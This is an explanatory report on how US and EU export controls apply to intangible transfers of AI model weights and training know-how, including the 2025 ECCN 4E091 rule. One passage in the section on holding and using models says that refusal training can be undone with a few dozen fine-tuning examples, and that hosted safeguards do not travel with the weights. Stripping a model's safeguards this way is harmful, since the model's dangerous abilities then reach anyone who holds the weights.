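# Controlling Intangible Transfers of AI Model Weights and Technical Data

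## What is an intangible transfer, and what are model weights?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get government permission before sending certain items abroad. The best-known examples are weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools or advanced computer chips. The same laws cover software and know-how, which can leave a country through intangible transfers. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), describes these as non-physical transfers, made for example by email or through the cloud.

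Whether a transfer is tangible or intangible depends on the medium. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, Bromley and Maletta (2018) classify sending a CD-ROM of controlled software abroad as a tangible transfer. Emailing controlled technical data to another country is an intangible transfer, as is travelling abroad to teach a workshop on controlled knowledge. British government guidance, *Export of technology*, likewise treats transfers on USB drives, laptops or paper as tangible and transfers by email as intangible.

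A trained AI model can be shipped on a physical device or transferred intangibly, such as over the internet, because its most valuable part is a set of numbers stored in files, called weights. Kolja Brockmann, a researcher at SIPRI, writes that transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models are almost always intangible, and that export authorities see much less of them than of shipments.

### How the system works for a crate

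A US company that wants to send a crate of advanced chips abroad must follow the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR.

The company starts with the control list. As BIS explains in its guide for exporters, each entry has a code that begins with a digit for the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and a letter for the product group (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology). In January 2025 the United States added an entry for certain closed model weights under the code ECCN 4E091, which classified them as technology in the computers category. An item that comes under the EAR but matches no entry is classified as EAR99. The company then uses the code to work out whether it needs a licence, which also depends on the destination, the end user and the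 end use.

The exporter next files a customs declaration. Under the *Foreign Trade Regulations* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, the exporter normally submits the shipment's details electronically before it leaves. Goods that need a BIS licence require a filing regardless of their value. The carrier may not load cargo unless the paperwork cites the filing or a valid reason for not having one. According to the regulations, the filings help officials identify suspicious shipments and, when necessary, confiscate them before export.

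Finally, officials can open a physical shipment. Under BIS's *Authorities of the Bureau of Industry and Security, Office of Export Enforcement*, officers can inspect, search and detain items at borders, ports, warehouses and freight forwarders' premises. They may check the contents against the declaration, take a sample for laboratory analysis, or stop the loading. Other countries also rely on border checks. In 2014 the World Customs Organization (WCO) wrote that implementing UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which aims to stop trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related items, "depends on Customs".

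### What drops out when nothing is shipped

The control list and the licence requirement still apply to intangible transfers. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines an export as an actual "shipment or transmission" out of the United States in any manner, so sending a file abroad over a network is an export, just as shipping a crate is.

Exporters file the declaration for physical goods but not for transfers over a network, because the Foreign Trade Regulations expressly exclude "electronic transmissions and intangible transfers". A developer that needed a licence to send weights to Singapore would file nothing with customs if it sent them over a network. If it shipped the same files on a hard drive, it would have to file the declaration and show the carrier proof of filing, and an officer could open the parcel.

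A transfer can also occur without moving the file, as when one person gives another a password or decryption key and the recipient opens the file from abroad. BIS requires the same permission for sharing this "access information" as for sharing the technology itself, if the sender knows that an unlicensed release will follow. Speech that reveals controlled technology to a foreign person is also a release under the EAR, and inside the United States it can count as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). The conversation may leave no record unless one of the speakers makes one.

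Officers can still demand a company's records, question its staff and seize intangible property. But they have no routine checkpoint for doing this before a transfer, and most of the work comes afterwards, such as the specialised audits Brockmann mentions, which use digital forensics to detect and prove violations. Bromley and Maletta point out that the lack of a clear physical footprint makes an unauthorised transfer harder both to prevent and to prove. Controls therefore rely heavily on companies and laboratories policing themselves, which can mean logging every email or server upload that contains controlled technology and checking the nationalities of the audience at a talk. As a result, the organisations that the law restricts also keep most of the evidence. Some difficulties also arise with physical transfers. Deciding whether a manual contains information necessary to produce a controlled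 item is just as hard when the manual is on paper.

The legal terms "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" come up repeatedly. If a Californian developer sends controlled weights to a data centre in Ireland, that is an export. If the Irish operator sends them on to a company in Singapore, that is a reexport, a movement from one foreign country to another. If that company then passes them to another Singaporean company, or puts them to a new use, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country.

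BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified software or technology as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Under these conditions, model weights can cross a border without legally being exported. The legally relevant event may come later, when someone abroad receives the key.

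### What weights are and how training produces them

A model is a program that runs a long series of arithmetic operations on an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created ECCN 4E091, describes how developers make one. They first design the architecture, meaning the operations and their arrangement, and write it as code. At this point the model's outputs are largely meaningless. Developers then train the model by feeding it large amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that make the results of some operations count more heavily than others.

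For a language model, each round of training begins with a guess at the next fragment of a text. The training program compares the guess with the real fragment and computes an error, L. For every weight w it works out how L would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. The total number of arithmetic operations it takes is the model's training compute, and the rules on frontier models often set a threshold at 10^26.

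BIS chose to control weights because they contain the result of an expensive training run. Someone who copies them gets that result without paying for the training. Basic architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reverse-engineer them, which BIS judged may be much easier than training a new set of weights.

### Holding a model and using one

Most people use AI models through an interface that sends their text to the developer's computers, where the model runs, and returns an answer. A model available only in this way is closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps the files private. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. Leung (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, reported one such release by a Chinese developer in July 2026. The EAR generally do not cover published information and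 software, so a developer might need a licence to send weights privately to a single foreign customer but may not need one to publish the same kind of file for anyone to download.

A model's host can put some safeguards in the software around the model, such as filters on questions and answers, logs, and a way to suspend accounts. These safeguards are not part of the weights, so they don't transfer with them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* notes that the Chinese company Z.ai can guard its own hosted service for its open-weight model GLM-5.2, but those protections are gone once someone runs the weights on other hardware. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with possible weapons uses, the model refused none of the tasks.

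Developers can also build safeguards into the model itself by training it to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals are stored in the weights and transfer with them, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. Researchers have tried to build models that resist such tampering, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a few dozen training examples can undo the current methods in minutes. So little training is needed because the dangerous ability is often still in the weights, and the new training only has to remove the refusals. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, also records that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can modify and use them just as freely.

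A developer cannot get model weights back once someone has copied them. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing to alert the developer, as there would be if someone stole a physical object.

### A trillion numbers on a wire

The size of a model's files is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, an open-weight model, has one trillion parameters (here, another word for weights). At one byte each, they fill 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10^12 bits. A link of 10 gigabits per second carries 10^10 bits each second, so the transfer takes 800 seconds, about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, a home broadband speed, it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Both figures assume that the transfer has the whole link to itself. A developer can deliberately slow the transfer by limiting how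 much data may leave its servers.

A real release gives similar figures. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is about 0.56 bytes per parameter. The model has nearly three times as many parameters as the one in the example but takes up only about one and a half times the space, because its numbers are stored at lower precision. It would cross the faster link in 21 minutes and the slower one in 35 hours.

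Training takes far more computing power. If a chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rating of an Nvidia H100, and sustains 40 per cent of that during training, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A run a tenth as large would still need about 3,200 chips for the same period. The size of the resulting weights does not reflect how much computation went into them. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte whether the developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train them.

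Running the finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold a terabyte of weights, and a practical system needs somewhat more for its working memory. A recipient of the weights therefore needs only a rack or two of hardware, while a buyer who wants to train such a model must get thousands of chips across a border, in crates that exporters declare and officers can open.

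### Weights, know-how and access

Three different things can leave a developer, and a control that works on one may do little about another.

The weights are the finished product of training. A recipient with modest hardware can run and modify them immediately and keep them permanently. However, the files do not include the training data or the training code, so they are not enough on their own to build the next model.

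Know-how is what a developer needs to train a model: the code, the methods, and the recipes for choosing and mixing data. Controlled information of this kind is called "technology" in US dual-use rules and "technical data" in US arms rules. Brockmann cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their control lists, which defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product. Much of machine learning falls outside that definition. In Brockmann's assessment, basic algorithms have so many uses that they mostly would not count as "required" for any particular controlled item. A decisive training method might also be short enough to fit on a page, or for an engineer to remember after changing jobs.

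Know-how is of limited use without the other things needed to apply it. Bromley and Maletta looked at past cases involving nuclear, biological and conventional weapons and found that technical data often had limited effect without people to explain it, and that data and expertise both often achieved even less without controlled physical goods. Training know-how fits this pattern well, since a recipe for a run of 10^26 operations is not much use to someone without the chips. Weights are different because they are more like a working machine than a blueprint, and controls on the large-scale supply of chips do much less to hold back someone who already has the weights.

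Access to a running model gives the user outputs without transferring the weights or the know-how, and the developer can monitor the traffic and close the account. The term "login" is therefore ambiguous in discussions of exports, since it could mean access to a chat service or to the storage that holds the weights, which can let the user obtain the model itself. Even with access only to outputs, a user who collects enough of them can train another model on them, a technique called distillation.

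## When does sharing technical knowledge count as an export?

In the United States, an engineer may need an export licence to explain a controlled chip design to a colleague at the next desk. Whether she needs one depends on what she explains, whether the information is already public, and the colleague's citizenship and immigration status. For dual-use items, most of the rules are in Part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The same rules apply to a secret method for training AI models.

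### How information becomes an export

BIS regulates information only if it counts as "technology", and there must also be a "release". A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code (a program in the form that people write and read), or when someone passes on either of them in speech or writing. There is no release if a visitor walks past a machine and learns nothing about how to build it. According to University of Pittsburgh guidance for staff, a foreign person in the United States can operate controlled equipment without an export licence, but may need one to receive the technology behind it.

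The earlier definition of a release, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), also included applying abroad "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". An engineer who went home and used what she had learned in an American laboratory could fall under that wording even if she never described it to anyone. BIS rewrote the definition in 2016, and the current version omits that clause.

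The permission rule for passwords, decryption keys and other access information also applies to people who use that information to release technology to themselves, such as a foreign employee who opens a controlled file with a borrowed password.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. If a French company that holds controlled US technology shows it to an Indian employee in Paris, that is a deemed reexport. Both terms cover technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. A US company can therefore give a foreign employee in its US office a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, but showing her the source code may be one. Emailing either version abroad is an ordinary export.

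### Whose nationality matters

US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), and people with refugee status or asylum are not foreign persons. Someone on a student or work visa is a foreign person, no matter how long they have lived in the country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a deemed export as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If someone born in Iran becomes a British citizen and takes a job in California, her employer checks the licence requirement for the United Kingdom. In guidance archived in 2008, BIS offered to decide cases where this status was unclear by looking at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

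The rules for military items are stricter. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover these items and the "technical data" about them. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, releasing this data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. If the British engineer was ever an Iranian citizen, showing her the data counts as an export to Iran as well as to the United Kingdom. Her employer might be free to show her the drawings for a civilian product but need a licence for the military version.

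The ITAR also go further than the EAR on access information. Inspection and conversation can release technical data under the ITAR, much as they can release technology under the EAR. But the ITAR definition reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56* also counts using a key or password to decrypt technical data outside the United States as a release, whether or not a foreign person reads the data.

### What the rules leave out

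Published technology and software are outside the EAR. BIS counts them as published once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, for example from a library, a public website or a conference open to anyone interested. Authors can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, as long as they intend to make it public if a journal accepts it. A separate exclusion covers what universities teach in courses listed in their catalogues.

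BIS keeps certain encryption software under the EAR even after it is published, along with files posted online that are ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm or its frame.

Fundamental research has its own exclusion from the EAR. BIS defines such research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion covers results the researchers intend to publish, but not controlled technology that a company gives them for the work. A sponsor can check a draft for its own confidential information without ending the exclusion, but once the researchers or their institution decide to keep a result secret, it can come under the EAR.

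This test depends on whether the knowledge is openly shared, regardless of how dangerous it is. An AI developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret cannot claim the exclusion for it, even if the science is basic. If the developer posts the method on a public website, it is published and the EAR no longer apply to it.

The exclusion for encrypted transfers, introduced in the previous section, depends on who can decrypt the data. Suppose a laboratory stores controlled files with a cloud company in Ireland. If the laboratory encrypts them on its own premises to the required standard and keeps the keys, it has not exported anything. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so an engineer can store files for her own later use. If the cloud company also has the keys, the exclusion does not apply, because a third party can read the files. BIS does not treat access to encrypted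 files as a release, so a foreign technician who handles them has not received any technology. The ITAR have a parallel exclusion for unclassified technical data, according to the eCFR.

### Software that stays on the server

Cloud computing complicated these definitions because a customer can use a program without receiving a copy. BIS addressed this in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's questions about a particular set of facts.

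In its January 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that let customers run programs or store data on remote computers. It concluded that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about customers' nationality. If a customer exports data from the service, the provider is not normally the exporter.

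Despite the opinion, a provider that sends a customer controlled software, or a manual that is not public, may still be exporting. US persons also need a licence for any service that they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. DeButts (2014), summarising the opinions for a law firm's readers, concluded that providers need not police activity on their servers but remain responsible for what they know.

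In its January 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, so it does not make a deemed export when a foreign network administrator on its staff monitors or screens that data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection is a good one because the definition of a deemed export depends on whether technology is released. The blog also noted that BIS had not settled whether the customer was liable. The encryption exclusion, which BIS added in 2016, now lets customers avoid the problem by keeping the keys, so that the administrator cannot read the data. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, the 2011 opinion covers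 only customers' content. A provider may still need a licence to show the same administrator other controlled technology.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), dealt with online shops where customers use an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. A foreign user sends data to a US server, which processes it and returns the results. BIS found that this involves no export of software, but added that there "may be export of technology". It did not explain when that would happen. Presumably, the results can carry controlled information abroad even though the program stays on the server.

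The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had all three opinions on its *Advisory Opinions* list in May 2026. None concerns a model that writes new technical explanations for its users, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations.

### An engineer at a US laboratory

Suppose a US laboratory hires an engineer who is a citizen of a country to which it can't export its chip designs without a licence. She lives in California on a work visa and has no other citizenship or permanent residency.

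Suppose a foreign national starts work at a laboratory, and on her first day a colleague gives her a folder of unpublished design data. If she reads it, the laboratory has released technology to a foreign person, which is a deemed export to her home country. The laboratory needs a licence before she opens the folder, even if she has no plans to leave and has signed a confidentiality agreement.

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), a review for the US Commerce Secretary, reported that an employer's licence application at the time had to include copies of the engineer's passport and visa, an account of the technology and her job, the laboratory's plan for protecting the information, and a résumé with no gap longer than 30 days. The Departments of Defense and State reviewed each application that went forward, and the FBI and CIA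 supplied checks. Processing took an average of 40 days, excluding any time on hold. Most licences came with conditions, typically a limit on the technical specifications the person could see. If the engineer later gets a green card, she is no longer a foreign person under the EAR, and the laboratory can show her the same folder without a deemed-export licence.

That week she also attends a lecture at a conference open to anyone interested. The speaker describes a chip design and places no restriction on what the audience does with the information. This is published information, so neither the speaker nor the laboratory needs a licence, even if the lecture covers the same subject as the folder. Afterwards a colleague from the laboratory tells her the unpublished settings that make the design work. That conversation is a release, because the exclusion covers only what the speaker made public.

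Back at work she uses a design tool hosted on the laboratory's server. She enters her own circuit and the tool estimates its speed. There is probably no release, because she hasn't seen the tool's source code and she already knew the circuit. If she asks the tool for a drawing from the laboratory's archive and it displays one, she has inspected controlled technology just as if she had opened the folder. The laboratory would need to restrict what the tool can retrieve for her even if it had a licence for the tool's software.

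She then visits her family abroad and logs in from there. Under the 2014 opinion, using the program remotely still does not export the software. But if the server sends her a controlled drawing, the drawing leaves the country, and that is an ordinary export. The case is harder when a general AI model composes the controlled information itself, an issue that became urgent with the 2026 US directive to Anthropic.

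### Origins of the rule and the dispute over nationality

The Deemed Export Advisory Committee traced the legal basis of the deemed export rule to the Export Administration Act of 1979. The rule's rationale is that people can take knowledge abroad as easily as a document. The committee gave the example of a US company that wants a foreign researcher to lead a project with possible military uses. The project suffers if the licence bars her from important information, but if it allows her full access, she may later take what she knows to a manufacturer in another country.

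Universities were less affected than companies because a 1985 presidential directive exempted fundamental research from the controls. In 2004 the Commerce Department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, proposed making the rule stricter by considering a person's country of birth as well as current citizenship. BIS also defined the "use" of equipment as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing, so information had to cover all six activities to count as "use" technology. The Inspector General proposed replacing "and" with "or", so that operating instructions alone could require a licence.

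BIS asked for comments in 2005 and received 311. Many commenters warned that the word "or" would bring routine laboratory work under the rule. BIS withdrew the proposals in May 2006, partly because it considered a person's chosen citizenship or residency more significant than where they were born. It also announced that an outside committee would review the whole system.

The committee's December 2007 report found the controls too broad, since they covered much knowledge that foreigners could get elsewhere. It warned that companies could respond by moving research abroad, and that the United States depended on foreign talent, with non-citizens earning two-thirds of the engineering doctorates at American universities. Physics Today's *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* also reported that stricter enforcement after September 2001 had burdened universities and complicated hiring in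 industry.

The committee also thought the rule was easy to escape. US citizens are exempt, yet most of the export violations the committee knew about involved US citizens. The definition of "use" joined six activities with "and", so two people could each learn three of them, and together learn all six, without a licence. The nationality test was also crude, making little distinction between someone who grew up in Iran and had only just become British, and someone who left Iran as a baby and had been British ever since.

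The committee proposed "high walls" around "small fields", meaning strict protection for a few technologies with serious military uses and much less control over everything else. For individuals, it wanted officials to judge "probable loyalty" from a person's country of birth, past residences, citizenship and activities. This would be more accurate in principle, but would require more information about each person and more discretion for officials. NFTC (2008), a US business association, joined eleven other business groups in questioning whether the committee's recommendations were practical.

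BIS still uses the most recent citizenship or permanent residency for deemed exports. For foreign companies that already have permission to hold US technology, Part 734 comes closer to the committee's idea. One option lets them share the technology with certain employees from third countries after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel, business relationships or a home there. An employee with such contacts is presumed to be a risk, but nationality alone does not bar access.

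As evidence of the danger, supporters of the controls can point to *Export Controls*, a December 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report cited an intelligence assessment that foreign access to sensitive technology had imposed a "significant but unquantifiable cost". The committee considers the visa system a poor substitute for licensing because most visa staff are not equipped to judge the security implications of new technology.

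It is much less clear how well the rule works. In fiscal year 2007, employers submitted 1,056 applications for deemed-export licences. BIS approved 85 per cent, rejected fewer than 1 per cent, and returned most of the rest without a decision, sometimes because the employer did not need a licence. Critics cited the low rejection rate as a sign that the rule required too much effort for its benefit. But strict licence conditions can also prevent a transfer, and some employers may never apply for people they expect BIS to refuse. Three companies had submitted 54 per cent of recent applications, which suggests that many other employers either did not need licences or did not know about the rule.

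GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that the United States approved about 1.05 million specialty work visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern between fiscal years 2004 and 2009. Over the same period, BIS's deemed-export licences covered 3,178 people from those countries, or about 0.3 per cent as many. Many jobs involve no controlled information, so the gap does not show that people without licences received technology illegally. But the Commerce Department was not using all the immigration data available to find employers who should have applied for licences. In 2006 it had also started a programme to check whether licence holders followed their conditions, but it stopped the programme after the 2007 fiscal year.

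GAO also found that the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, had applied for 37 deemed-export licences on Commerce's advice. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it no longer needed to apply. The confusion was over the definition of "use", although its wording had not changed.

### How European Union law differs

The EU's main law on dual-use exports, Regulation 2021/821, covers many of the same intangible transfers. Sending controlled software or technology electronically from the EU to another country is an export, as is making it available electronically to people outside the EU or describing the technology to them over the telephone. A German laboratory that gives a partner in Singapore access to controlled drawings on a server may therefore need an export authorisation.

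The Regulation has no general equivalent of the deemed export. If the engineer from the earlier example lives and works in Germany, her employer can show her the controlled design data without exporting it under the Regulation, whatever her citizenship. Emailing the data to her home country would be an export. The American committee reported in 2007 that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export-control groups with a deemed-export rule, and that other countries relied largely on visas, intelligence and commercial secrecy laws.

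EU law regulates some face-to-face help as technical assistance, which includes training, advice and passing on working skills. The rules can apply when someone in the EU helps a temporary visitor who lives outside the EU, whatever the visitor's nationality. The assistance must relate to a listed dual-use item and raise concern about a particular end use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. The provider needs authorisation if the authorities say that the item may be for such a use. A provider who already knows this must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. Member states can extend these requirements to unlisted items.

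The research exclusions differ too. The EU excludes information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", work aimed mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles, without a specific practical goal. In the United States, applied engineering can qualify as fundamental research if the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to. A European team doing the same work may have to treat its unpublished results as controlled technology when emailing them to a collaborator outside the EU, even if it plans to publish them a month later.

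## What did the January 2025 US rule on closed model weights require, and what became of it?

Before January 2025, the US control list had no entry written for model weights. BIS created one, ECCN 4E091, in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule covered chips. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country but exempted many sales to close partners, and the part on weights followed the same pattern. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026.

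### Which weights needed a licence

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold that also appears in China's 2026 draft controls. Parameters meant any values a model learns during training. Exporters had to count operations from fine-tuning and any other later training, but not from collecting and curating the training data. A company that further trained someone else's model therefore had to add its own operations to the original developer's.

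It is less clear how an exporter should have counted the computing power used to generate training data with another AI model. The amount can be large, and an exporter could have argued that it was part of collecting data, not training.

Two notes narrowed the entry. Note 1 excluded published weights, so a developer could post a model of any size on a public website without a licence. It also let companies train a published model further and keep the result private, up to a limit of 2 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 per cent of a reference number, whichever was higher.

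Note 2 set the reference number, which can be called N. It was the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. Note 2 also excluded any model trained with fewer than N operations. A closed model above 10^26 was therefore free of the control if either of these was true:

- it was a published model with no more than max(2 × 10^25, 0.25 × N) operations of private training on top
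- its total training compute was less than N

Suppose the most capable open-weight model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, and N is also 9 × 10^25. The allowance for further training is 2.25 × 10^25 operations. Company A trains the model on its own documents for another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. Company B instead trains the model for another 4 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.3 × 10^26. Neither company publishes its version.

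Both totals are above 10^26. Company A stayed within the allowance, so ECCN 4E091 does not cover its weights. Company B went over the allowance and its total is also above N, so it needs a licence to send its weights abroad.

Suppose another developer then publishes a better model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which raises N to that number. The allowance rises to 3.75 × 10^25, which is still less than Company B added. But Company B's total is now below N, so Note 2 exempts its weights from control even though the model has not changed. A company in this position could wait for such a model to be published instead of applying for a licence.

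BIS described this exclusion in two ways that can give different answers. In the rule's explanatory preamble, it wrote that the control left out closed models "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but Note 2 compares training operations. If Company B used unusually good methods, its model might beat the new open model despite using less compute. The model would then need a licence under the preamble's test. Under Note 2, the answer depends on whether the operations "needed" to match the open model are the number its developer actually used or the smallest number that would have been enough.

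Exporters could decide for themselves whether a model was excluded. They could rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. They could also ask BIS for a formal classification.

### Who could receive the weights

Exporting, reexporting or transferring weights covered by ECCN 4E091 required a licence for every destination. BIS created an exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for companies from the United States and 18 partners. The partners were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

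The exception depended on where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A French company could receive the weights at a data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company's subsidiary in Paris could not use the exception. Nobody could use it to send weights to Macau or to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

Anyone outside the exception had to apply for a licence, and BIS was inconsistent about how it would judge applications. In one passage of the preamble, BIS said it would apply a presumption of denial to "every license application" involving these weights. In a later passage, it limited this presumption to destinations outside the partner list and gave those on the list a presumption of approval. The regulation itself set a presumption of denial if the end user or its ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed places, and did not mention approval.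 The table compares the later passage with the regulation.

| Recipient | Could use the exception? | Presumption in the preamble | Presumption in the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French company in France | Yes | Approval | None stated |
| French company's site in Brazil | Yes | Denial | None stated |
| Brazilian company's subsidiary in France | No | Approval | Denial |
| Brazilian company in Brazil | No | Denial | Denial |
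| French company's site in China | No | Denial | None stated |

The regulation is the binding text, so the Brazilian company's subsidiary in France should have expected a refusal. BIS probably did not intend the result for the French company's site in China, since keeping advanced models out of China was one of the rule's main aims. Some cross-references were also wrong, including the one for weights produced abroad, which pointed to the review policy for chips.

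### Conditions on storage

Companies using the exception had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements, which BIS took from its guidelines for approved data centres. Exporters had until January 2026 to comply.

The first set covered the building and its systems. The data centre had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's security level for cloud systems that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

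A second set dealt with the weights. The company had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It also had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, work out the rate at which each needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and cap its output at that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only narrow functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning.

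For a model that fills one terabyte, the six-month test corresponds to about half a megabit per second:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^5 bits per second

A home broadband connection of 100 megabits per second is about 200 times faster, so many ordinary interfaces would have needed the extra restrictions.

The last set, on staff, required the company to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems and to run a programme to detect insider threats. The company was not supposed to give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. People who had worked for private companies from those countries needed additional vetting.

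### Foreign employees, foreign training and cloud customers

BIS classified weights as technology, so showing them to a foreign employee in the United States could have been a deemed export. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 partners. A laboratory in California could therefore let a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff access the weights without a deemed-export licence, although it might need one to show her a controlled chip design. The exemption did not cover a visiting researcher from China.

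This spared laboratories from applying for a licence for each foreign engineer who worked on a model. It also meant that licensing did little to reduce the risk of an employee copying the files, so companies had to rely mainly on their own security.

The rule also reached weights trained outside the United States through a foreign direct product rule, which applies US law to some goods and technology made abroad with controlled American inputs. Here the inputs were advanced chips and servers, which BIS treated as major components of the "plant" that produced the weights. For example, if a company in Abu Dhabi had used controlled chips to train a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model met the other tests, the company would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model later on other hardware would not have removed the licence requirement.

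BIS justified the extension by arguing that a foreign-trained model posed the same risks as an American one, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. However, the rule could not apply to a developer that trained its model entirely on hardware outside US jurisdiction.

BIS added a warning sign for cloud companies, "red flag 28", to its "know your customer" guidance. It applied when a provider supplied computing power to train a model covered by ECCN 4E091 for a company headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. BIS gave the example of a foreign company's US subsidiary that rents American servers. The provider hands over the finished weights inside the United States, which is not an export, but the subsidiary may then send them to its parent. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If the customer did,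 the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

BIS concluded in its 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* interprets ECCN 4E091 and the red flag as an attempt to close this loophole, because they effectively restricted the cloud training services that providers could offer Chinese companies. This reading is persuasive for training runs above the threshold. A provider would have had good reason to turn down a customer whose parent company was almost certain to be refused a licence for the resulting weights, even though the red flag did not prohibit the service.

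ECCN 4E091 also helped define the limits on chips. Buyers who received many chips under the exception for partners had to certify that they would not rent them to outsiders to train models covered by the entry. Approved data centres needed permission to train such models outside the listed places.

BIS chose not to place new restrictions on using models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a hosted model. Customers around the world could therefore keep using a model whose weights they could not receive. In its guidelines for data centres, BIS added that API access would become prohibited only if equivalent restrictions also applied to computers in the United States.

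### The case for the control and the objections to it

BIS mainly argued that weights are hard to replace, because a foreign government without them would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own model, and the rest of the rule restricted those chips. It justified the presumption of denial by arguing that even one diversion, for example to a terrorist group, could do permanent damage.

A licence requirement does little to stop thieves, but it can reduce the number of places where weights are stored and improve security there. The rule's storage conditions applied to weights that companies sent abroad under the exception. Its provisions on weights set no such conditions for developers that kept their files on their own servers in the United States, even though those servers are an obvious target.

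The 10^26-operation threshold is open to challenge because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. BIS acknowledged that developers of closed models had found better algorithms that produced more capability from the same computing resources. It also wrote that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities". A very efficient model below the threshold could therefore be more dangerous than a less efficient one that needed a licence.

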